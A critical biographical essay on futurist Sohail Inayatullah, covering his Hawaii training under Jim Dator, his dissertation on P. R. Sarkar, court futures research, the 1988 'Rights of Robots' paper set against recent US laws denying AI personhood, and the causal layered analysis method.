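# Sohail Inayatullah: a futurist's career from Hawaii to the UNESCO Chair in Futures Studies

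## Training under Jim Dator at the University of Hawaii, 1976 to 1990

Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist and futurist born in Lahore in 1958, trained at the University of Hawaii. He later devised causal layered analysis, a method of examining an issue at four levels. His 1988 article with Phil McNally, "The Rights of Robots", was an early argument that machines would one day hold legal rights.

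His father did research for the United Nations, and Inayatullah grew up in several countries. In a 2020 interview collected in *Meet the Futurist*, a page on Metafuture, the website he runs with the futurist Ivana Milojević, he listed Bloomington in Indiana, Flushing in New York, Geneva and Kuala Lumpur before Honolulu. Sarkarverse's *Sohail Inayatullah*, an entry in a small wiki about the Indian philosopher P. R. Sarkar, adds Peshawar and Islamabad. In another interview on Metafuture, he said the moves had shown him how readily people recognise only their own culture's values. He also recalled seeing, at fifteen, a film based on the futurist Alvin Toffler's work in which a couple walking hand in hand among trees turn round and are shown to be robots. These memories may not be exact, since he was speaking more than forty years later and his own workshops ask people to find the story behind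 their lives.

Inayatullah also wrote the fullest account of his university years, *Learnings From Futures Studies* (2013), for an issue of the *Journal of Futures Studies* honouring his teacher, Jim Dator. It is a warm tribute that mentions few quarrels, and most of what is known about the classes and the doctoral committee comes from it.

### What Dator taught

In early 1976 Inayatullah's roommate told him he had to take a course from a hippie professor named Dator. That autumn, at the start of his second year, he enrolled in "Introduction to Futuristics", which met in a sort of basement under Sinclair Library. Dator taught through stories, drew on many disciplines and pressed the students to design the future they wanted.

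Futures studies is the academic study of possible, probable and preferred futures, and of how ideas about the future shape action now. Dator, a political scientist, taught it at the university's Manoa campus, and futurists call the approach that grew up around him the Hawaii school or Manoa School. Its first principle, alternative futures, is that there are always several possible futures to study rather than one to predict. A former student writes in *A Methodological Interlude*, a blog post from the Institute for the Future, that nobody can predict "the future" because no such thing exists.

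In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009), Dator recalled that he began as something of a positivist, confident that good data and sound models would reveal the one true future. But he kept finding forecasts that contradicted each other. Some writers expected new technology to carry industrial society into a prosperous "post-industrial" age, others expected overpopulation and exhausted resources, and each forecast made sense to anyone who accepted its premises. So he stopped asking which was right and began to collect the forecasts as "images of the future". He took them from corporate plans, politicians' statements, opinion polls, science fiction, his own students, and the final paragraphs of essays that ended by looking ahead. He decided that nearly all of them fell into four groups.

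In continued growth, the economy expands indefinitely and public life exists to keep it expanding. This is the official view of modern governments and schools. Collapse means a fall to a lower level of development, or extinction, through war, environmental damage, disease or a failure of will. In a disciplined society, people give up endless growth and order their lives around values that may be religious, ecological or political. In a transformation future, technology remakes life itself and humanity takes on a "posthuman" form.

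Dator described four futures, in a few lines each, for his students at the International Space University in Strasbourg. In the growth future, transnational corporations run huge regions where the infrastructure works well but a vast underclass has little or no employment. In the collapse future, a long depression has driven the very rich into walled cities, and they fly from one to another. In the disciplined future, self-sufficient communities are loosely connected and trade only to keep their neighbours' goodwill. In the transformed future, artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work.

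He wanted people to do more than read these. In the full exercise, organisers assign each group to one future and tell its members to accept it as the place where they live. The group works out what most people there do all day and which of today's worries have disappeared. Then it judges how likely and how desirable that future is, and names five things to do now to bring about the good parts and five to prevent the bad. In August 2006 his colleagues staged this for more than 500 citizens planning for Hawaii in 2050, with four decorated rooms and actors playing representatives from each future.

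Dator insists that none of the four futures is a best or worst case, since even collapse would benefit some people, and some would welcome it. He also holds that all four are equally probable in the long run. This is a strange belief for him, because it still assigns probabilities to the futures, and the essay offers no evidence for them. The claim makes better sense as a rule for running workshops, where treating the futures as equally likely keeps a group from dismissing the one it dislikes.

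The 2009 essay describes a mature method, but students in 1976 may have learned an earlier version. *Futures Timeline*, a chronology in the repository of OCAD University in Toronto, dates Dator's published model of images of social change to 1979.

Emerging issues analysis is the search for developments that decision makers barely notice but that could have a large effect. Inayatullah credits Graham Molitor with inventing the method in the 1960s. His favourite example is the suggestion that feeding children meat might one day count as child abuse. Few people hold that view, but if they take it seriously for an hour, they have to discuss the meat industry and who has the right to decide how a child eats. At a meeting of European and South-East Asian officials, one delegate grew so angry at the idea that he began poking Inayatullah, protesting that his own children were healthy. Inayatullah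 concluded that the method works, but the delegate's reaction shows only that the example provokes people, which is just the first half of what the method is meant to do.

In the 2020 interview on Metafuture, he spoke more frankly about the method's limits. Emerging issues have little data behind them, so an analyst can easily be wrong, and officials who act early may stop an issue from becoming a trend. This makes the method hard to evaluate, because a predicted problem may fail to appear either because the analyst was wrong or because officials acted on the warning.

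Dator also spoke of "decolonising" the future, an argument Inayatullah traces to a 1975 text. Some societies have a head start in researching and making the future, so their picture of it crowds out everyone else's. Dator wanted developing countries to stop following the Western model of development and form their own images of a good society. Inayatullah's example is the many African communities that adopted mobile phones without ever installing landlines. This only partly illustrates the idea, since a society can skip a stage of Western development and still pursue the same goal.

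### The degrees

After the introductory course, Inayatullah took whatever else Dator taught. In 1979 he received a BA in liberal studies, a programme that let students design their own major, and his was spirituality and social change. He then entered the master's programme in political science with a focus on alternative futures. In a course called "Politics of the Future" he met Christopher Jones and Wendy Schultz, who both became well-known futurists. After a year and a half of coursework, he did his internship with the Hawaii courts.

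Inayatullah describes the department as radical. Students had a say in hiring professors, and visitors such as the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein kept the arguments about theory going. He thought the prevailing opinion that money was evil and that taking a job meant selling out was unhealthy. Dator disagreed with it too, built the internships into the degree and took students to his paid workshops. At one of these, for the Federal Credit Union in the early 1980s, Inayatullah gave a talk on the rise of China. He was nervous, spoke too fast and gave too much detail. He noticed that Dator showed no anxiety, because Dator treated every workshop as an experiment that might fail.

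In 1987 Inayatullah's father telephoned to say it was about time he did his doctorate, and he enrolled again. Dator chaired the committee, mostly left him alone, and used his skill at mediation to win over the other members. Inayatullah's subject was closer to macrohistory, the study of large patterns of change across societies and civilisations, so Dator left the advice on content to Johan Galtung, the Norwegian peace researcher, who was teaching courses on it. Michael Shapiro, a critical theorist, advised on poststructuralism, an approach to studying how language and power make some ideas seem natural and others unthinkable. Inayatullah says he passed his examinations with "ease" (his quotation marks), and he received his PhD in 1990.

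### The dissertation on P. R. Sarkar

Prabhat Ranjan Sarkar was an Indian philosopher and activist who founded the spiritual movement Ananda Marga. In *Sarkar's spiritual dialectics. An unconventional view of the future*, written halfway through his doctorate, Inayatullah (1988) conceded that Sarkar might not consider himself a futurist but argued that his ideas were oriented toward the future, in a way quite unlike Western forecasting.

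In his dissertation, *Understanding P. R. Sarkar* (1990), Inayatullah set out "not to explain but to understand" Sarkar's thought. He asked what it means, where it comes from and what people can do with it, and left aside whether it predicts events correctly. He called this a critical interpretive approach. He applied it in the opening chapter by telling Sarkar's life twice, once sympathetically, following the pattern of the mythological hero, and once suspiciously, examining the political purposes such myth-making serves.

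The second chapter presents Sarkar's work as a political asset that lets people hear previously silenced voices. The next two chapters cover the assumptions in Indian thought that Sarkar inherited and altered, and Indian ideas of time, space and power. Inayatullah then describes Sarkar's version of history and compares him with other macrohistorians, including the Chinese historian Ssu-Ma Chien, the fourteenth-century North African scholar Ibn Khaldun, Hegel, Marx, Toynbee and Galtung, who sat on the committee. A chapter on science and social theory comes before the conclusion.

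Sarkar's theory describes social change as a cycle of eras, each named after a class. The workers' era comes first, followed by those of the warriors, intellectuals and capitalists, and the capitalist era ends in a workers' revolution. In an essay on the Metafuture website, Inayatullah writes that a society declines from its peak when those in power exploit others or when its empire overreaches. "Imperialistic warriors, cunning intellectuals, and clever merchants" have each, he says, denied rights to women, peasants and children, and drawn labour, ideas and wealth from the edges of society to its centre.

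Sarkar adds that people can turn this gloomy cycle into a spiral. The order of the eras stays fixed, but a society that changes its basic structure halfway through its decline can start to rise again from that point. It then repeats some patterns while still moving forward. For Sarkar, this forward movement is ultimately spiritual and depends on economic progress. He compared the rhythm to breathing, in which a pause gathers strength for the next effort. The dissertation calls the intended outcome a spiritually led permanent revolution.

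Much of the theory depends on the leaders. Inayatullah's description of the "Sarkar game", a later workshop exercise by Peter Hayward and Joseph Voros, suggests that they must serve others, protect them, create new ideas and use money for the good of all, combining the virtues of the worker, the warrior, the intellectual and the merchant. This ideal is attractive, but if every class that has held power has abused it, the theory needs a good reason to expect better of people who combine the powers of all four.

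Inayatullah declines to treat Sarkar's work as a predictive theory, but he ends *Understanding P. R. Sarkar* by forecasting that Sarkar's ideas and movements will most likely be among the most significant of the coming century, "if not centuries". A quarter of the way into that century, there is little sign of this beyond Sarkar's readers, and the forecast seems to reflect a follower's hope more than a research finding.

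### Three ways of studying the future

Inayatullah writes less as a disciple in his other work of 1990. *Deconstructing and reconstructing the future. Predictive, cultural and critical epistemologies* (Inayatullah, 1990), published in the journal *Futures*, examines what planners and futurists assume about knowledge. He argues that the two groups' assumptions are more alike than different, though the groups may think of themselves as separate. For him, the important division is between predictive, cultural and critical approaches to the future.

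The essay on Metafuture makes the same division, with "interpretive" in place of "cultural". A predictive futurist tries to forecast and control the future, and might give a company early warning of a rival technology. An interpretive futurist studies how different cultures imagine the future, and might help a social movement describe the one it wants. A critical futurist asks what harm a given view of the future does, and to whom, and takes apart its categories to make room for other policies. Predictive futurists treat time as a neutral measure that needs no comment, while interpretive futurists find that cultures construct it differently, as in the classical Indian scheme where the ages decline from gold to iron. Inayatullah treats the three approaches as a continuum and says that many thinkers use more than one. He also calls the choice between them political, a decision about which kinds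 of social theory should count as legitimate.

The essay's critical approach, which Inayatullah later turned into a workshop method called causal layered analysis, clearly shows Shapiro's influence. Sarkar's influence is also clear in how Inayatullah gives each of Dator's images of the future a shape. A straight line represents continued growth, and catastrophe if that growth goes unchecked, while a circle represents a return to the past and a spiral represents transformation.

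Dator and Inayatullah meant different things by transformation. For Dator, whose outlook was secular, it came from robotics, genetic engineering and the settlement of space. Inayatullah remembers that when campus politics in the 1970s favoured a green return to simplicity and spirituality, Dator spoke up for artificial intelligence and recombinant DNA, and declared his love for Waikiki, which most people in Honolulu dismissed as a tourist trap. Inayatullah drew on Sarkar's Tantra, a spiritual tradition centred on meditation, and looked for a change in consciousness and in who holds power. Inayatullah's fellow student Jones found his inspiration in Gaia, the idea of the Earth as a living whole.

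Dator seems to have disagreed with his students most of the time but not to have lowered their grades for it. He asked them to work out what their worldviews implied for the futures they imagined. Inayatullah writes that Dator did not try to convert them, "even if they may have tried to convert him".

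## A futurist in the Hawaii courts, and "The Rights of Robots", 1981 to 1998

Inayatullah's internship at the Hawaii Judiciary, the state's court system, grew into a job that lasted about ten years. Dator had persuaded the courts' director, Lester Cingcade, to start a futures research programme, and students from the political science department worked in it. Inayatullah joined with a classmate, Wayne Yasutomi, and eventually coordinated the group. In his 2013 tribute to Dator, Inayatullah admitted that the interns "really did not know what we were doing" and that the courts were not sure what they wanted.

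### Futures research in a court system

In *Linking the Present and the Future in Judicial Bureaucracies*, written while he still worked for the courts, Inayatullah (1992) gave them more of the credit. He traced the programme to the leadership's unhappiness with its own planning. The courts had planned by listing problems, and their planning conferences ended up in arguments about matters such as parking. In 1979 the leaders began a broader project to ask what the courts were for, and futures research grew out of it. Both accounts can be true, since Dator would have found it easier to persuade managers who already wanted something better. Cingcade (1983), in *Future of the Judiciary*, described a planning process that followed major social trends and looked for "transformational events" that might alter those trends or challenge how the courts worked.

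Much of the work was ordinary, such as forecasting caseloads, studying how proposed laws would affect the courts, and making the case for raising judges' salaries. The researchers also wrote papers on emerging issues of the kind Dator had taught them to look for, including the use of brain drugs in sentencing, the secession of Hawaii, and the possible collapse of the courts. Dator, Cingcade, and a committee of court leaders met the interns regularly to discuss such issues, and a newsletter, later called *Justice Horizons*, summarized them.

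A shift of power inside the courts then pushed the researchers towards shorter-term questions, such as whether funding and staffing would keep up with caseloads. Managers valued this work because it helped them justify their budgets. The work also kept the programme respectable, though a competent planning office could have done most of it without futurists.

In 1989 the Chief Justice proposed a congress at which judges, lawyers and members of the public would discuss what the courts should become. It met in Honolulu from 6 to 8 January 1991, as Inayatullah (1991) recorded in *Judicial foresight in the Hawaii judiciary*. Speakers covered demography, technology and the world economy. Small groups then wrote scenarios and recommended more mediation, more outreach, and ways of settling disputes that suited Hawaii's different cultures. The recommendations went to a commission, which Inayatullah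 feared might "merely conclude its work with a glossy proceedings". In 2013 he recalled hundreds of participants and dozens of recommendations, but did not say whether the courts adopted any.

The programme ended in the early 1990s. Inayatullah's tribute gives no reason, but his 1992 article describes weaknesses that may have contributed. The researchers wrote in the language of social science and never turned their scenarios into court rules or draft laws. They hoped to raise "future awareness", which nobody could measure, and they offered several futures to managers who wanted one plan. He also saw a conflict that better writing would not have resolved, because judges decide by precedent while futurists begin with the future people want. Even so, he thought courts were well suited to futures research, since judges with long tenure can look further ahead than politicians.

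Inayatullah claims that the programme impressed other American states and that thirty-two of them eventually set up judicial foresight commissions, but he gives no source for the number. Counts from the time are lower. In *Judging the Future*, Fuller and Boersema (1992) found nine state judiciaries, including Hawaii's, that were doing or had finished this kind of long-range planning. In *Conducting State Court Futures Activities*, Pilchen and Ratcliff (1993) described work in twenty-two states, but they included conferences and research as well as commissions. More states may have followed after 1993, or Inayatullah may have counted any futures activity as a commission. It is safer to say that about twenty states had taken up the idea by 1993.

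Hawaii's influence on them is easier to show. Fuller and Boersema, who worked on Colorado's project, relied on a 1991 guidebook that Dator's research centre helped produce. But the State Justice Institute, a national funding body, paid for the Colorado project and co-sponsored a conference on the future of the courts in San Antonio in May 1990. Inayatullah wrote that this conference made it much easier to hold the congress in Honolulu, so Hawaii learned from the national movement as well as leading it.

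### The case for robot rights

*The rights of robots* (McNally and Inayatullah, 1988) became the programme's best-known paper, on its strangest subject. It was published in the journal *Futures*, and the Metafuture website carries the text under its subtitle, *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*. Phil McNally was also a planner with the courts, and the courts gave both men research time to write it.

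McNally and Inayatullah start from the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who had argued in the 1970s that trees and rivers should have legal rights. Stone observed that each extension of rights to a new kind of holder had previously seemed a bit unthinkable, and that people had mistaken a legal convention for a fact of nature. McNally and Inayatullah list slaves, women, children and foreigners among those the powerful once defined as less than human, and they place robots in the same position.

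This history is a good answer to anyone who rejects robot rights merely because they sound absurd. It is a much weaker reason to expect robots to gain rights, because it includes only cases in which an idea that once sounded absurd was accepted. The people on the list could also suffer and protest, and critics dispute whether a robot could ever suffer.

"The Rights of Robots" then argues that the objection depends on a Western view of life. It quotes the writer Jamake Highwater's description of a Native American collective that includes rocks, trees and animals as well as people. Sarkar, the subject of Inayatullah's later doctorate, held that mind exists in everything to some degree, most in humans and least in rocks, and that a sufficiently subtle technology could become a better carrier of it. The paper also says that Buddhists see all things as persons, though it admits that the Buddha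 never drew up rights for robots. On these views, a robot would deserve rights for what it is, regardless of its likeness to a human.

"The Rights of Robots" gives each tradition a few sentences, usually drawn from one writer, and its argument may be too broad. If mind is in everything, a toaster has some claim to rights as well, so the authors need another test to decide which machines matter. They allow for a hierarchy among living things but don't say where robots would stand in it.

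McNally and Inayatullah cite the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig for evidence that a machine could be alive. His 1981 article "Frankenstein Unbound" collected claims that machines could learn from mistakes, reproduce and repair themselves. McNally and Inayatullah expect religious critics to reply that God gives souls only to people, and humanists to reply that life is flesh and blood. They think such objections will lose their force as people live with robots, much as owners come to see human traits in their pets. They mention ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a therapist and whose users became convinced that it understood them, though they concede that such computers "clearly" do not think. Their forecast depends on what people come to believe about robots, so it could come true even if the robots felt nothing.

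Stone also defined a legal right. To hold one, a thing must be able to bring a legal action, the court must take injury to it into account, and any relief must benefit it. If a master sues over the beating of his slave and keeps the damages, the slave has no right in this sense. The holder need not sue in person, since a guardian can sue for a child and could do the same for a stream or a robot.

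McNally and Inayatullah explain how such rights come about using a sequence from Neal Milner, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, who based it on studies of women's, children's and disabled people's rights. People first come to see the group as rational, and an ideology then develops to justify this view. Authority over the group begins to change, and supporters form networks with lawyers. Legal representation becomes available, then routine, and finally the government represents the group. They took the sequence from a 1980 grant proposal and call it just a general model. They expected the first step to be the hardest for robots, because Western law regards only independent adult persons as rational.

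### A robot guard shoots an intruder

Lehman-Wilzig proposed six areas of existing law that courts might apply to intelligent machines. The paper's example of a robot guard that shoots an intruder shows how these areas differ.

Product liability law would treat the robot guard as a complicated machine. The manufacturer may have to pay, and so may importers, retailers, repairers and the inspectors who certified it. "The Rights of Robots" predicts that manufacturers will deny blame on the grounds that the robot has reprogrammed itself or that its new owner has reprogrammed it. Because a robot has no money, the other parties would have to pay the whole bill.

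Because the guard moves about and seems intelligent, a court might instead apply the law on dangerous animals. This would change little about who pays, but Lehman-Wilzig thought it the most critical step because the law would be treating a machine as having a degree of consciousness. He believed further steps would then become inevitable. That prediction seems too strong, since courts have long held owners liable for dangerous animals without making the animals legal persons.

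McNally and Inayatullah thought slavery law was the most likely model, given how the powerful treat everyone else. Under it, the robot guard could not sue if the intruder damaged it, and its owner would be liable for the shooting. But an owner facing a large claim would want to argue that the robot understood what it was doing. If a court agreed, the robot might then be able to bring its own cases. The paper's most original idea is that an owner's attempt to escape blame could help create a new holder of rights.

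Diminished capacity covers people who are legally independent but less able to understand the consequences of what they do. "The Rights of Robots" questions whether this fits robots, since it expects them to be highly intelligent and treats their morals as the greater concern. It instead compares the guard to a clever child, "high in brain power and low in wisdom", but does not say who would then compensate the intruder.

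The law of agency covers those who act on another's behalf. An agent needs no legal standing of its own, and even a slave or an infant can be one, so the guard could count as the agent of whoever posted it. Lehman-Wilzig thought this category was tailor-made for robots. McNally and Inayatullah found it useful but suspected that robots would need entirely new law.

None of these categories settles how to punish the guard. "The Rights of Robots" suggests reprogramming it, destroying it or giving it to the injured person to put to work. The paper considers one real death, that of a machinist in Michigan whom an industrial robot pinned against a safety pole. The law treated his death as an industrial accident.

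### The forecast and the law in 2026

McNally and Inayatullah saw a "strong possibility" that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, or between 2013 and 2038. They expected this to happen in a crisis, when legal confusion threatened the economic system, and only if it strengthened capitalism, a link they called unfortunate. They did not ask for robots to have the same rights as humans, and they presented their long list of possible demands, from time off work to marriage with humans, as questions. Elsewhere in the paper, they less cautiously called robot rights "an eventuality".

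U.S. law has so far moved the other way. In 2022 Idaho became the first state to pass a statute against personhood for artificial intelligence. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), a survey from June, lists a Tennessee bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it that spring. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also counts Tennessee as having passed such a law, one of four states to do so among the twelve where legislators have introduced them.

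Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). He also worried about people trying to marry AI companions. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). In criminal cases, the Kentucky bill would block the defence that McNally and Inayatullah expected owners and manufacturers to use.

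The laws nearly reverse the paper's argument. The text in *Idaho Legislation* denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It belongs to the part of the code on who can be a party to a lawsuit, so it rules out the first of Stone's conditions for holding a right. Utah's list, in Counsel Stack's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), includes land, bodies of water, plants and the weather. The legislators evidently agreed with the two futurists that robots and rivers raise the same question. Idaho also preserved the status of existing corporations, so its objection was not to artificial persons as such. This fits the two futurists' suspicion that the law recognizes new persons when commerce needs them.

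The forecast runs to 2038 and could still come true. Legislatures can repeal these laws, which apply in only four states, although The Regulatory Review argues that they close the question permanently. A state could also protect robots without making them persons, as cruelty laws protect animals, though it is debatable whether such laws give animals rights. On the evidence of late 2026, however, the paper was better at identifying a future controversy than at predicting how lawmakers would respond to it. McNally and Inayatullah described how rights emerge but gave little thought to opponents who might legislate first.

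### Ridicule and reply

"The Rights of Robots" was ridiculed before it was published. McNally and Inayatullah wrote that government officials questioned the credibility of an agency that paid for such research, and that many futurists disliked it too, especially those who cared about the environment. Ten years later, in *The Rights of Your Robots*, Inayatullah (1998) called the paper the most ridiculed thing he had written. The futurist Hazel Henderson agreed to join an internet discussion group on condition that nobody brought up the rights of robots.

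His Pakistani colleagues had a more serious complaint, that he was worrying about robots while Pakistanis lacked human rights, economic rights and rights to their own language, and had only the "right to be brutalized by our leaders". Inayatullah replied that people resist robot rights partly because they imagine a fixed supply of rights, in which any right given to a robot is taken from a person. He saw centuries of revolts by peasants, workers, women and colonised peoples as a long movement towards more rights. He thought the refusal even to consider robots was an example of how people treat anyone they regard as other. He also called for a world government that would guarantee language, religion and a basic income in the form of purchasing power.

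This answers the charge that he was indifferent to human rights, but his colleagues were also complaining about his priorities, and a futurist's time is limited. His own forecast supports their complaint. If robots gain rights only when that suits capitalism, they may well gain them before the poor do, and he admits in the essay that a world where technology has rights and street children do not would be unjust.

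He also changed his account of the paper's purpose. In 1988 its stated aim was to convince readers that robots might have rights within 25 to 50 years. In 1998 he still insisted that robots would have rights one day, "to be sure!", but said the main purpose had been to show that rights are conventions. By 2013 he presented the topic mainly as a way to make people rethink where rights come from. The later purpose is easier to defend because no court ruling or statute could prove it wrong.

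Some later scholars have taken the question seriously. Gellers (2021), in *Rights for Robots*, approaches it through animals and nature, as McNally and Inayatullah did, but has far more law to draw on. Ecuador gave nature a chapter of its constitution in 2008, a river in New Zealand has rights, and American municipalities had passed or proposed nearly a hundred ordinances on the rights of nature by 2018. McNally and Inayatullah had expected respect for nature's rights to come first and make robot rights easier to understand, and the first part of that prediction has partly come true. For robots, the closest example Gellers reports is the "citizenship" that Saudi Arabia granted in 2017 to Sophia, a humanoid machine, which critics dismissed as marketing. Gellers also asks a narrower question than the 1988 paper did, about the conditions under which some robots might be eligible for moral or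 legal rights. McNally and Inayatullah were early contributors to this line of argument, though the similarity does not show that Gellers took it from them.

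## Posts in Australia and Taiwan, causal layered analysis and the Journal of Futures Studies, from the 1990s

Inayatullah left the Hawaii courts in the early 1990s and moved to Brisbane, where he worked at the Communication Centre of the Queensland University of Technology (QUT). The exact year of the move is uncertain. He led a seminar at Southern Cross University, also in Australia, in 1994, and his articles from 1995 to 1998 give QUT as his address.

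The centre studied how new communication technologies would affect society and policy. Governments and companies were then promising an "information superhighway". In *Bringing multiple perspectives to Australia's communication futures* (Lennie, Hearn and colleagues, 1996), Inayatullah and his four co-authors objected to letting entertainment and commerce shape it, and asked for designs that would serve cooperation, gender equity and social justice.

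Inayatullah was most likely a researcher at QUT without a professor's rank. Some biographical notes call the post a professorship, but records from the time do not support this. A contributor's note in *The American Journal of Islamic Social Sciences* describes him as a political scientist at the Communication Centre and lists his seats on two boards, so it is unlikely to have left out a professorship. The catalogue entry for *Communication futures*, an editorial by Inayatullah and Stevenson (1998), gives their university but no rank, which is weaker evidence because such entries often omit ranks. A later biography calls him a "visiting academic".

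### Tamkang and the adjunct posts

According to biographical notes, Inayatullah held a visiting chair at Tamkang University, near Taipei, and a chair at Trier in Germany in 1999, and was a professor at Tamkang from about 2000. In *A Created Future*, a 2024 history of futures studies at Tamkang, Leong calls him a long-time professor there but does not give a start date.

Inayatullah did not have to live in Taiwan. *Futures at Tamkang University* (Inayatullah, 2003) gives his affiliation as the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, where he was an adjunct professor, attached to the university without a regular post, from 2001 to 2020. From 2011 to 2014 he was also an adjunct at Macquarie University in Sydney, in its centre for policing, intelligence and counter-terrorism. The speakers' page for the twelfth Asia-Pacific Futures Network conference still lists the Sunshine Coast post,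 probably because someone copied an old biography.

In the 2003 article he attributed the growth of Tamkang's programme, at a time when others feared budget cuts, to the protection of the university's founder, Clement Chang, who was a futurist. Chang had met the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn in the United States in the 1960s, and under him Tamkang made every undergraduate take a futures course. In about 2019 Taiwan's education ministry made the university drop the requirement, and in 2024 the futures institute merged into a department of education. Inayatullah told Leong that futures studies had been the university's crown jewel, which also made it "an easy target".

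### The four levels

Inayatullah and his QUT colleague Tony Stevenson first presented causal layered analysis (CLA) in 1993, at a course in Bangkok run by the World Futures Studies Federation, an international association of futurists. Inayatullah (1998) gave the full account in *Causal Layered Analysis*, an article in the journal *Futures*. The abstract of a later chapter with the same title, by Inayatullah (2017), dates the invention to the late 1980s. But in the notes to the 1998 article, he recalls a 1990 conference in Budapest where the futurist Richard Slaughter sorted futures studies into shallower and deeper kinds. Inayatullah saw there that the sorting could become a method, so the early 1990s is the safer date for the invention.

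CLA starts from the idea that how people frame a problem determines which solutions they consider and whom they expect to act. Inayatullah's running example is overpopulation. The first level, the litany, is the official public account of the problem, made up of trends and numbers that the news media present without connecting them and often exaggerate. People who stop here tend to feel helpless or wait for the government to act. At the second level, social causes, the analyst looks for the economic, political and historical factors behind the trend, such as rising birth rates and a lack of family planning. Policy institutes and most academics work at this level.

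At the third level, worldview, the analyst asks which assumptions make the problem look the way it does, whoever the actors are. For population, the analyst might consider what different civilisations expect of a family, how little power women have, and why experts worry more about the number of births than about consumption. Inayatullah holds that the language of a debate helps to create its subject, and he asks why planners speak of "population" rather than "community" or "people". At the fourth level, myth and metaphor, the analyst looks for the story or image beneath the worldview and for another to replace it, such as people as a creative resource. Those expected to solve the problem change with each level, from governments and corporations to partnerships, then to citizens and voluntary groups, and finally to leaders and artists.

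The analyst then has to work back up through the layers. A new metaphor should suggest a different worldview, which suggests different institutions and, at the top, different policies. Inayatullah warned that without this step an analysis would produce better categories but not wiser policies.

Parking, which had bogged down the Hawaii courts' planning conferences, shows how the solutions differ in kind. A city short of parking can build more spaces, encourage people to work from home, hand out spaces by lottery so that wealth and rank no longer decide who gets one, or ask whether it needs cars.

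In *Pedagogy, Culture and Futures Studies*, Inayatullah (1998) described a workshop from his own practice in which CLA is one step. The group first discusses emerging issues and what-if questions to loosen its expectations. After the layered analysis, it writes scenarios and agrees on a vision. Participants then do backcasting, imagining that the vision has come true and "remembering" the events that led to it.

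### Traffic in Bangkok

At the 1993 course, participants applied the method to Bangkok's traffic. At the litany level, the problem was congestion and pollution, and the solution was to hire transport consultants. At the level of social causes, the group blamed a lack of roads and proposed that the city build more and that drivers get mobile phones in the meantime.

At the worldview level, the participants blamed Thailand's model of industrial growth and an outlook they traced to colonialism, in which the city is better and country people are idiots. Wealth collects in the capital and people follow it, so the solution at this level was to decentralise the economy so that people would not feel they had to leave home. The fourth level required new metaphors of what it means to be Thai, drawing on local self-reliance, farming and the country's varied traditions. A government that based its policy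 on these metaphors would spend on the provinces before the ring road.

The third step is useful, because new roads may fill up if people keep arriving. But the second step is very limited. The group named one cause, a shortage of roads, before moving on to colonialism. Inayatullah mentions no discussion of railways, buses or the price of driving, which a transport economist would have tried first. The Thai case also lacks a particular image at the fourth level.

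At a seminar on falling enrolments at Southern Cross University, staff first wanted the government to pay for more scholarships. They then considered whether a job boom was drawing students away, and whether conventional teaching still suited the job market. At the deepest level of the analysis they found two images, the university as a prison and the university as a garden of knowledge, and they used the garden to imagine the institution they wanted. A later workshop with the university's senior managers about a cut in government funding went badly. Inayatullah called it the least satisfying of all his analyses, because everyone in the room made their living from the way of thinking he was asking them to abandon.

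His best evidence for the fourth level comes from teaching abroad. Some futurists use an exercise that asks whether the future is more like a roller coaster, a river, an ocean or a game of dice, and they count "ocean" as the most optimistic answer. In Islamabad in 1995, a student objected that an ocean has no direction and asked Inayatullah who would want to live in an entirely open future. She offered an image of Muslims praying towards Mecca. In Fiji, Pacific islanders proposed a passenger in a car with a blindfolded driver. The exercise had no place for either answer, and futurists using it might have scored the student as a fatalist when she was objecting to its scale of optimism.

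### Poststructuralism and Sarkar

Causal layered analysis takes from poststructuralism the habit of asking who gains when everyone accepts one description as the truth. The 1998 article turns this habit into five tools. Deconstruction examines whom a text favours and whom it silences, and genealogy traces how an idea came to dominate. Distance uses a scenario to make the present look strange. "Alternative pasts and futures" treats history as one version of events, often the victors', and reordering knowledge compares how civilisations classify the world. Inayatullah knew that strict poststructuralists would refuse to call this a method, but he presented it as one.

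They would also have objected to ranking the layers by depth. Inayatullah's teacher Michael Shapiro, whom he quotes, wrote that every interpretation of order is "an arbitrary imposition", and on that view no interpretation is deeper than another. Inayatullah took the idea of depth from other sources. Sarkar, drawing on Tantra, taught that the mind has layers, from the body through the conscious mind to three superconscious levels. The German historian Oswald Spengler held that reality is deep or shallow, as opposed to true or false. CLA therefore combines a theory sceptical of foundations with a spiritual psychology that has one. This works well enough in a workshop, but the article never explains why myth should lie beneath economics rather than beside it.

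Inayatullah wrote on Spengler for *Macrohistory and Macrohistorians* (1997), which he edited with Johan Galtung, another of his doctoral teachers. The book compares about twenty thinkers by what they believe drives history and what shape they think it takes. It argues that each saw a pattern the others missed, so readers learn more by comparing them than by choosing one. Including Sarkar implies that he belongs in the company of Marx and Toynbee. *Understanding Sarkar* (2002), which grew out of Inayatullah's dissertation, argues this at length. Neither book tests the theories much, and a cycle of eras can fit almost any history if the historian can decide when each era ends.

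*The Causal Layered Analysis Reader* (2004), a collection of theory and case studies that Inayatullah edited, contains the fullest defence of the method. In the introduction, he argues that postmodernism freed research from a single modern frame but left every frame equally valued, which doesn't help someone choose a policy. To rank the frames, he turned to Vedanta, a school of Indian philosophy that describes the mind as five sheaths, with truth emerging as a person moves inward. He also split the worldview level into four parts: the interests of the parties, their ideologies, their civilisations, and the limits of what people in their era can think.

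### Criticisms and replies

In 1998 Inayatullah himself listed several weaknesses of CLA. The method does not forecast. A group can spend so long questioning a problem that it never designs a policy, and the categories may dampen newcomers' imagination. He also said that CLA is too difficult for some people, especially empiricists who insist on being right and relativists who deny that there are layers at all, though this is more a complaint about his critics than an admission of weakness.

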